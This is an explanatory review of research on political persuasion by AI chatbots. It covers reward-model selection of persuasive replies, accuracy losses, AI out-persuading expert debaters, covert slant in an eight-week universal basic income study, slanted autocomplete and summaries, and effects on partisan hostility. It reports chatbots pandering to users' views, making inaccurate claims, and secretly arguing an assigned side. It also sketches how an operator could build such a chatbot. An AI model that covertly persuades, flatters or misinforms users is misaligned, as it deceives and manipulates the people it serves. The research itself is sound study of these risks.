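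Suppose a participant writes that rent control keeps their neighbours housed. The candidate replies are an explanation of a general principle of economics, an account of what happened to the number of rental flats in a particular city, and a story about a landlord. If the reward model predicts shifts of 4, 7 and 5 points respectively, the participant gets the reply about the city. This selection does not change the chatbot itself, whereas the training in El and Zou's simulations changed the model that wrote the statements.

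The method can only help if the possible replies differ. The researchers suspect this is why it did less for the leading companies' models, whose answers tend to be more alike. But it made a small open model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small political group could download such a model and add a reward model, although it would first need thousands of conversations with known results.

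An operator could train a reward model on anything it can measure. If it asked users to rate the other party before and after each conversation, it could use the same method to select the replies most likely to lower those ratings. The study measured only opinions on issues, so it can't show how well this would work.

Personalization had surprisingly little effect. The researchers tried giving the model a person's starting opinion and reasons, and training it on those together with demographic details, but no version added more than one point. A chatbot told that its user is a tenant may well choose a better example, but most people seem to respond to much the same arguments. The study tested only single conversations, though, and a chatbot that has talked with someone for a year has more information to draw on.

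### Facts, accuracy and persuasion

The fact-heavy prompt was more persuasive than prompts based on storytelling or on appeals to the listener's moral values. Some of these did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 with the fact-heavy prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The reward model also increased the number of claims, though nobody had told it to look for facts.

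Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the study's conditions. The researchers didn't assign chatbots an exact number of claims, so part of the link may come from something else that fact-heavy replies have in common, such as seeming well prepared.

The researchers checked the claims with an AI model that could search the web, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the fact-heavy prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by about 2 percentage points.

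The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. People would therefore hear about 7 inaccurate claims instead of 1, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of 5. Either kind could account for the greater persuasion, so the results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

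Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccurate claims make a chatbot more persuasive by telling a large open model to invent information. The model became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the study, chatbots that made more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

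Inaccuracy may be a side effect of saying so much. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which worked on the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model may run out of reliable facts and carry on with weaker ones. If so, an operator could make a chatbot more accurate, but somewhat less persuasive, by having it write less.

Requiring a chatbot to be accurate probably reduces its persuasiveness much more when the position it argues for is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. When the researchers instructed the model in a further experiment to use only accurate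 arguments, it lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

This suggests that some partisan messages need falsehoods much more than others do. An operator could argue for a lower corporate tax with a long list of true statements, leaving out the ones that favour a higher tax. Persuading people that Trump won the 2020 election would be much harder without false claims. The instruction may also have made the model more hesitant when it argued for a conspiracy theory, so the loss of false evidence may not explain the whole drop.

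In Lin's experiments, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing ones in all three countries, although all had instructions to stick to facts. The right-wing candidates' positions may have been harder to defend accurately, or the models may have learned fewer good arguments for them in training. It is unclear from the reports which explanation is correct, and an operator who supplied better material could fix only the second problem.

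### Against debaters and canvassers

A persuasive effect of 10 points is easier to interpret when compared with what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched people in Britain with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the ten policy positions and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

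The debaters moved people 8.3 points. The AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a fundraising company. Among people who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to one of the human groups.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their own past conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, a gain that could be due to chance, but the AI was still more persuasive. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly.

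The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The results may not apply to other formats, because a chatbot that talks aloud can't deliver 300 words in a second, and a canvasser on the doorstep has a face and a voice that were missing from the typed contest. The contest also didn't compare the AI with partisan television.

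People in the contest also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. Their belief that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

### When users know which side the chatbot is on

An openly partisan chatbot gives up the appearance of neutrality. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how losing that appearance might affect a chatbot's ability to persuade. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen. ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful and had three rounds to talk them out of it.

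Before the conversation, one group of participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A second group read this too, along with information about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with Trump or with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever they would like less. A third group read only that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of which way, and a control group read nothing.

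On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 in the control group and by 0.86 among those who had seen the photograph, which the researchers report as a 28% reduction in persuasion. With the text alone, the reduction was 23%. The general warning about bias made almost no difference, so the idea that the chatbot belonged to the other side apparently put people off. People who got the strongest warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more.

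This is better evidence than Fisher's finding that noticing bias offered no protection, because here the warning was randomly assigned. But both results may be right. Someone who notices halfway through that a chatbot leans conservative has already read several of its arguments and may not think of it as an enemy, while a warning at the start gives people a reason to resist from the first message.

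An openly partisan chatbot would probably lose at least 28% of its persuasive effect when talking to the other side. The participants read only a few paragraphs about a familiar product, and most had no strong political opinion about it. Democrats would have much less doubt about the leanings of a chatbot whose own company advertises it as right-wing. Still, the warned participants moved nearly three quarters as much as the control group. A partisan brand may lose more influence because some opponents never use it, which an experiment with assigned conversations can't measure.

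DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test a chatbot that people believed was on their own side. Users might resist such a chatbot less, and it would still have some views to change, because few people agree with their party on everything. For example, a conservative chatbot could try to persuade Republicans who favour rent control to oppose it. Whether a shared label would help is an open question. An operator who mainly wants to convert people from the other party has a clear reason to hide the chatbot's slant.

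### Whether persuasion resembles outrage

The most persuasive chatbots in these experiments made one checkable claim after another, and Lin's were also polite. This approach has little in common with the outrage that Berry and Sobieraj studied on talk radio and cable. Training with a reward model based on changes of opinion led chatbots to state more facts, whereas ranking by replies made X's feed angrier. What an operator chooses to reward could matter a great deal, because a company that wanted to convert its opponents would have little reason to insult them.

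None of the experiments compared an insulting chatbot with a polite one, though, so they can't show that outrage fails to persuade. Facts can also make people angry. A chatbot could answer every question about crime with twenty accurate statements about offences by the other party's officials and supporters, and a researcher who only counted its claims would rate it as well informed.

Facts also seem less useful for getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Only those who entered their name and email address on a separate website counted as having signed. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the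 second.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a prompt that combined every strategy raised it by 23.7. Emotional appeals raised signing more than facts did, but were not among the top three strategies.

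The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, but the signatures they produced came mostly from people who already did. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. If it holds, a partisan chatbot could matter politically without changing many minds, by getting users who already agree with it to sign, donate or perhaps vote. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, however, so the effect may not extend to turnout.

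### How long the effects last

Some of the change lasts for weeks. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, as did about a third of the effect in Lin's experiments. The longest follow-up was in the contest with debaters, where Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

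Even a faint effect after ten months suggests that participants weren't just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since people in a paid survey would hardly keep that up for so long. But an effect that faint also means a single conversation in spring would probably do little for a candidate in November. An operator would need users to come back, and these experiments don't show whether a tenth conversation adds as much as the first or almost nothing. An eight-week trial of a chatbot with a hidden slant comes closer to testing repeated use.

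The main problem with paying participants is that the experiments can't show whether people would otherwise have the conversation at all. Participants in the *Science* study could have left after two exchanges but usually stayed for more, which suggests they found it interesting. But they had already agreed to spend time on a survey, nobody interrupted them, and no rival chatbot argued back. At home, the same person might ask one question about a candidate and skim only the first paragraph of the answer.

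Suppose that 8% of adults, the share who told Pew they used chatbots for information on the 2026 elections, each had one conversation as persuasive as those in the contest, all with chatbots on the same side. By a rough calculation, average opinion among all adults would shift by about 1 point at first, and about 0.15 points of that shift would remain several months later. Assuming that every chatbot argued for the same side makes these figures too high, but assuming only one conversation per person could make them too low.

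## What hidden slant does in ordinary use

Someone can use a chatbot for months without mentioning politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a hidden slant can do in ordinary use. They gave voters a chatbot for everyday tasks and had it slip in political arguments when it could.

### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

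The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. The chatbot could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, much like a commercial one. For about four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it.

The study then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version of the chatbot with an extra system prompt about universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. This version argued against UBI with users who supported it and for UBI with users who opposed it. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the extra prompt. At the end, one of these groups, with 632 people, also had a single conversation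 with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to add one or two sentences about universal basic income (UBI), at most once per conversation, when subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation came up. If there was no opening, it was not to mention UBI. Another AI model checked whether the mentions sounded natural, and the platform cut closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

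The researchers chose UBI partly because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to many everyday subjects. Both reasons should have made the chatbot's job easier.

| | Eight weeks with the hidden instruction | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a 5-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
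| Typical length of the passages naming UBI, per conversation that raised it | 54 words | 212 words |

For the third row, the researchers counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes vote and any other answer as a no, so the percentage points in that row are shares of people, not points on an opinion scale. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance. The effect of 0.034 standard deviations is barely distinguishable from zero, and the weekly surveys showed no sign that it grew over time.

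### Why so little got through

The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had never encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

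The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to slant its answers on many partisan subjects. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday money and work.

If the instruction had no effect on the 40% who never encountered UBI, the other 60% must have moved by an average of 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is still about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

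Velez and colleagues make a similar calculation but count only people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. Not every mention of UBI was such an argument, because the chatbot often conceded UBI's benefits before criticizing it. Their estimate is 0.068 standard deviations. So even if every user had heard an argument, the average effect would only have doubled, to about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

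The arguments were also short. Two sentences in an answer about a household budget give the user little to think about, whereas the chatbot in the open conversation could keep answering objections. Over the eight weeks, the average person in the group had only about 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for argument heard more arguments, and their views didn't shift more. But that comparison was between averages of about 1.9 and 0.8 conversations, so it can't show what the effect of fifty would be.

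Timing probably explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers asked people about UBI right after the open conversation, while many in the other group had last seen it mentioned days or weeks earlier. The hidden instruction's effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey. These people weren't a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

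The tenfold difference compares a fresh effect with a partly faded one. The open conversation's effect would presumably have faded too. If it had faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the large British study, 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would have remained after a month. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small.

### Whether effective persuasion has to be open

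Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which would make the company easier to regulate and more likely to lose customers. A chatbot that raises politics more often or argues harder is easier to notice, as Grok's unprompted replies about South Africa showed.

Even with this restrained version, participants were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were all between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations. Participants trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. But everyone earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so the message counts are weak evidence of whether real customers would leave.

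The researchers' own pilot test, run before the UBI experiment, is the best evidence against their conclusion. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further in its direction than the balanced version did, nearly half the effect of the open conversation about UBI. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and after about nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero.

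Velez and colleagues regard the pilot as close to open persuasion because they told participants what to discuss. But participants knew only that they might encounter persuasive material somewhere in the study, and the chatbot was instructed never to disclose which side it was on. Hidden persuasion seems to work fairly well once the conversation is on the right subject, but an operator has trouble choosing the subject while keeping the slant hidden.

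An operator could have the chatbot wait until users ask about politics and then give long, slanted answers. According to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A general lean to the left or right would affect many more of these conversations than a campaign for one policy.

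Velez and colleagues reply that a broad lean would also give outside auditors more to find. That should worry a company that sells its chatbot as neutral, but it would matter much less to one like Gab, which advertises its politics.

They also accept that an effect this small could matter in a close election. But the average effect could be even smaller for a company promoting one side, because the experiment gave every user arguments against their own view. About a third of participants opposed UBI at the start, and the chatbot moved opponents by about 0.057 standard deviations. If a company argued only for UBI and its existing supporters didn't become more supportive, the average shift among all users would be about 0.02 standard deviations.

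### Slant inside another task

People often bring a political subject to an AI tool while doing something else, such as writing a post or looking up a fact, so the tool's operator doesn't need to raise it. In two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, researchers asked more than 2,500 people to write short essays on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Some wrote alone, while others had an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favoured one side.

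People who saw the biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position on a 5-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About three quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The effect is about as large as the 0.49-point shift from the open conversation about UBI, though the two studies asked different questions.

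Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a similar influence in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an experiment with 1,506 people writing about whether social media is good for society. To learn how this influence works, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions, in *Reactive Writers*.

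The suggestions usually appeared after the writer had paused for about two seconds, often before they had worked out what to say. Writers then judged the suggestion instead of searching for their own idea, and often built on it. Topics that the tool suggested were more likely to appear in the essay, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. This could explain why people's views still shifted when they accepted no suggestions. Writers also felt in full control because they could edit every word. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three studies, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

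Naaman and his colleagues tested a disclaimer like those warning that a chatbot can make mistakes, and people remained highly susceptible. A warning may work better before a conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) randomly showed some people a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views, and report that it gave some protection. People can probably guard more easily against a chatbot that argues with them than against an AI that finishes their sentences.

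Summaries can be slanted too. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on four public issues. Most pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries affected people's attitudes and support for policies, even when the summary appeared halfway down the page. People who knew little about the topic or trusted AI more were the most affected.

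Slant can also influence readers when every fact is correct. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either in Wikipedia summaries or in accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Those who read GPT-4o's default version gave slightly more liberal answers than Wikipedia readers to questions about subjects such as strikes, by 0.14 standard deviations. A deliberately liberal version doubled that effect to 0.28. A conservative version moved readers 0.13 in the conservative direction, mainly those who were already conservative.

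The effect of the default version suggests that leftover slant can matter even when no operator intends it, though it may matter less in a conversation. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that voters moved by 3.5 percentage points when the researchers steered the models, but found no detectable effect when the models conversed naturally. Karell said in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that the modest effects of AI summaries "could compound" for frequent users. That is plausible. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys do not support it, but their participants heard too few arguments for the surveys to rule it out.

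The chatbots in a study of defence spending came closer to ordinary persuasion. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 336 Americans talk to a neutral chatbot or to one secretly instructed to argue for higher or lower spending. The slanted versions used accurate information and appealed to fiscal responsibility without naming fiscal conservatism.

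Support for defence spending rose by 0.18 points on an 8-point scale among people who talked to the chatbot that favoured an increase, and fell by 0.25 points among those who talked to the neutral one. That gap of 0.43 points is unlikely to be due to chance. With the chatbot that favoured cuts, support fell by 0.44 points, which was not clearly different from the neutral result, although Wise and colleagues say in their summary that both slanted chatbots worked. They attribute the effect to framing alone, but they also instructed the chatbots to "persuasively convince" people, so the experiment can't separate the effect of framing from the effect of that instruction.

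Their counts give little support to their further claim that arguing against people's values often backfired. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 ended up wanting more spending, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. The 32 liberals they describe as backfiring against the chatbot that favoured an increase had kept their original answers.

All of these experiments found effects larger than that of the hidden instruction about UBI, largely because the researchers made sure the subject came up. Wise and colleagues required at least six exchanges about defence spending and left out 178 of the 514 people they had recruited, including those who stopped too soon and at home would just have closed the window. In the other experiments, the researchers showed slanted text to everyone they meant to influence. Several experiments also measured opinions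 immediately afterwards, before any effect could fade.

Slanted autocomplete would still have few chances to influence people in ordinary use, since most people rarely write about the death penalty. But when someone does, the tool can influence what they write without changing the subject, so they miss the clearest sign that something is wrong. Logs of how often people write about politics with autocomplete on would help show whether the half-point shift matters outside a study.

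### From basic income to a partisan product

The UBI experiment used a general assistant, and an openly partisan chatbot would face different limits. Its users may come to it to discuss politics, so it wouldn't have to wait for the subject to come up. But they would know its political leaning, and Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

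Revealing a chatbot's slant would matter most with users who oppose its views. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning about ChatGPT's bias cut the share of people who completely reversed a strongly held economic belief from 34% to 22%. But a partisan chatbot could still hide some of its slant, because users who know it is conservative may not know which facts it has left out of an answer about tariffs.

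UBI is also a poor subject for studying hostility. Politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so an argument about it gives people little reason to despise the other party. Velez and colleagues report no measure of how participants felt about either party. A chatbot secretly instructed to inflame its users might have more opportunities, since it could blame the other party for anything from grocery prices to a cancelled train. But users are more likely to notice an insult than a sentence about cash payments.

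The clearest anger in these studies appears in Wise and colleagues' transcripts. Eight of the 60 conservative men became confrontational, mostly with the neutral chatbot or the one that favoured cuts, and one participant swore at it repeatedly. They were angry that the chatbot wouldn't agree with them, which would seldom happen to users of a chatbot on their own side.

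## Whether chatbots inflame their users or calm them

Wise and colleagues' confrontational participants were angry at the chatbot. Some writers expect chatbots to make people less angry at each other.

### The case that chatbots calm people

In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay from March 2026, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public by letting almost anyone reach a large audience. He thinks this also gave more influence to the public's biases and ways of talking. Chatbots would do the reverse, he argues, because someone who asks one about vaccines or tariffs tends to get an answer close to what experts think. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams's claim that chatbots "shift influence back towards expert opinion".

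According to the news site Hvylya, Williams builds on the writer Dylan Matthews's argument that chatbots bring people's pictures of reality closer together after social media pulled them apart. Williams also compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. Lippmann argued that the modern world was too large for anyone to understand at first hand, so societies needed these bureaus to gather facts scientifically and explain them to citizens and policymakers. In a second article, Hvylya reports Williams's view that commercial chatbots are now making this idea real.

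All of this concerns what people believe. Agreeing on facts would reduce hostility only if people dislike the other party partly because they have false beliefs about it. Two voters can agree on the inflation rate and still blame each other for it.

Burn-Murdoch tested part of the argument in a March 2026 *Financial Times* article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He had Grok, GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek discuss politics with users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and each chatbot discussed each topic several times, according to Hvylya. Half of the simulated users had political views based on survey data, and the other half had no background.

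Grok moved most users to the right, and the other three chatbots moved most users slightly to the left. But all four moved hard-liners on both sides towards the centre, even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics.

According to UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch calculated a user's new position as a weighted average of their starting position (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%). Suppose positions run from −10 on the far left to +10 on the far right, and a chatbot answers at +2. A user who starts at +9 ends at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, and one who starts at 0 ends at 0.4. The chatbot has moved the hard-line conservative towards the centre and the centrist slightly to the right, much as Grok did.

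This formula counts any answer milder than a hard-liner's own view as moderation, and it doesn't allow for users who resist or get annoyed. The test therefore measures what chatbots say to people with extreme views, but only assumes how much those people's views would change.

James Rosen-Birch, who wrote the UnHerd article, objects to that assumption. Burn-Murdoch based it on the large British study of persuasion in *Science*, but the chatbots in that study were instructed to persuade people, unlike ordinary chatbots. Rosen-Birch also doubts that one language model's effect on another is much evidence of its effect on a person. His complaint that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy is weaker, because Burn-Murdoch reports that the results held after he took it into account.

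In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users who had different political personas but never stated their ideology. The conversations covered immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and did so most with extreme personas. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. In some conversations, the chatbot encouraged the user to act on their views.

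Both results could be right. If a chatbot would normally answer at 0 but shifts to +5 for a user at +9, it has pandered, yet Burn-Murdoch's formula still predicts that the user will move from +9 to +8.2. But a real person at +9 might take the answer as support and move to +10. Neither study can show which happens without testing real people.

### What AI companies have reason to build

Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, object that today's chatbots are a poor guide to later ones. In 2009, Facebook replaced its chronological feed with one that ranked posts by popularity, and Twitter and YouTube later made similar changes. Brady and Finkel argue that these companies wanted attention to sell to advertisers, and that divisive posts held users' attention, even though none of the companies wanted to polarize anyone.

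Chatbots now carry advertising too. OpenAI began showing ads to ChatGPT's free users in early 2026, and within six weeks it had more than 600 advertisers and ad revenue running at over $100 million a year. Google told advertisers that it planned to put ads in Gemini. OpenAI has promised that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", but Brady and Finkel think this promise doesn't address the danger. They argue that even if advertisers never influence an answer, a company that earns money from people's time will tend to design its chatbot to prolong conversations, and people seldom keep talking to a chatbot that tells them they are wrong.

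One reply is that AI companies sell accuracy. Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration may also use it to check a contract or fix a computer program, and a flattering answer about a contract could cost them money. Companies that pay for a model's work have even more reason to want correct answers. Grok gives this reply some support, since the version that xAI sold to businesses lacked the public version's political instructions and gave much more neutral answers.

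Users find out fairly soon when a chatbot's code doesn't run, but they may never find out that its answer about immigration flattered them. This makes it much easier for customers to punish a company for bad code than for bad political answers. A company could therefore sell a chatbot that is accurate at work but simply agrees with users about politics at home.

For an openly partisan operator, the dispute matters less. Its customers came for its politics, and it can please them without keeping anyone else.

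### Reddit after ChatGPT

The strongest evidence from ordinary life comes from *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), the Reddit analysis that Metaxa and Engler cite. The researchers studied millions of comments posted on the site's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They measured slant by comparing the comments' wording with that of speeches in Congress, much as Gentzkow and Shapiro did with newspapers.

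After the release, the average shift in slant was large enough to move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Hostility fell, with toxicity dropping enough to move a comment from the middle of the range to about the 20th percentile.

Reddit doesn't record who used ChatGPT, so the researchers estimated it from signs such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was to a language model. Comments that seemed AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered, which looks like sycophancy. This echoing made comments more extreme when people replied to their own side and milder when they replied to the other side, but the increase in extremity was larger than the decrease.

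The ideological shift was concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed the clearest signs of AI help. Civility improved much more widely, even in comments that people seemed to have written without AI. Wang and colleagues think politer habits spread through the forum. They may be right, but other changes on Reddit at the time could also have affected those comments. They did test other explanations for the ideological shift, including the midterm elections three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and found little support for them.

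Polite comments are also weak evidence of warm feelings, because a chatbot can turn "you people are idiots" into a measured paragraph without changing what the writer thinks of the reader. The more worrying possibility with an openly partisan chatbot is that its users could become more extreme and more polite at the same time. Researchers who only counted insults would mistake this for an improvement.

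### Ten minutes with the other party

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans for *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. In one, 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o about environmental policy. The researchers had instructed it to answer as a typical member of the party the participant opposed. After the conversation, participants rated that party 4.3 points higher on the feeling thermometer than before.

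This study had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same question twice. In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 679 Democrats to talk to a Republican chatbot, debate cats versus dogs with an ordinary chatbot, or play Space Invaders. Those who talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, versus 17.0 and 17.1 in the other two groups. The 12-point difference is large, but people who had spent ten minutes on Republican opinion could guess the study's purpose more easily than those who had played Space Invaders.

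The conversations also affected what people did. In a study of 1,069 people that used the touchier subject of immigration, participants had to choose between spending three minutes talking with a real supporter of the other party or thinking about their own death. After a chat with an opposing chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% after a chat about cats and dogs.

Most of the warmth faded within a week. In a final study of 1,104 Democrats, the immediate effect was 0.46 standard deviations, but a week later it was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers combined this study with the earlier one, the effect after a week was 0.12.

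Correcting mistaken beliefs seems to explain part of the effect. Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products, and those whose estimates improved most also tended to warm most toward them. This supports the step Williams's argument needs, at least for one mild subject. The Republican chatbot was clearly more hostile to green products than real Republicans were, but it was still closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses.

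A partisan operator could use the same mechanism in reverse. A chatbot that portrayed the other party as worse than its users already believed would presumably make them feel colder toward that party, and it could do so with carefully chosen real quotations. None of the five studies tested this.

Few people would seek out a chatbot that speaks for the other side. In another of the studies, participants found three minutes with a real opponent about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about their own death. Three minutes with an AI opponent was equivalent to 5.1 minutes, which is much better but still too unpleasant to make a good product.

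### When allies disagree and opponents agree

A stand-alone partisan chatbot would usually speak for the user's own party and agree with the user. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) included such a chatbot in a trial with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans. Each participant picked an issue that mattered to their vote and wrote a few sentences about it. They then had up to four exchanges with GPT-4.1, which played either an ally from their own party or an opponent from the other, and either agreed or disagreed with what they had written.

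At the start, people rated their own party at 74 on average and the other party at 27, a gap of about 47 points. Kim and colleagues compared the other three groups with the people who had talked to an agreeing ally. The table also shows how much the gap changed within each group. Those changes come from a second model, so the two columns of changes don't match exactly.

| Chatbot's role | Gap compared with agreeing ally | Change within the group | Satisfaction compared with agreeing ally (5-point scale) |
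|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing ally | – | +1.8 | – |
| Disagreeing ally | −3.1 | −1.0 | −0.80 |
| Agreeing opponent | −5.3 | −3.0 | −0.28 |
| Disagreeing opponent | −3.0 | −0.9 | −0.71 |

The opponent chatbot that agreed with users worked mainly by making them warmer towards the other party, while the ally that disagreed worked mainly by making them cooler towards their own. The result for the opponent that disagreed is less certain, because the effect shrank to 1.8 points among people who correctly noticed whether their chatbot agreed with them, and could be due to chance.

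People's own positions on the issue hardly changed in any group. Kim and colleagues therefore found a change in feelings with little change in opinions, the reverse of what most persuasion experiments look for.

Part of the apparent calming in the other groups reflects growing polarization among users of the agreeing ally, the baseline for comparison. The gap in that group grew by 1.8 points, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 3.0. In the second model, this rise accounts for almost two thirds of the difference between the agreeing and the disagreeing ally, and more than a third of the difference between the agreeing ally and the agreeing opponent.

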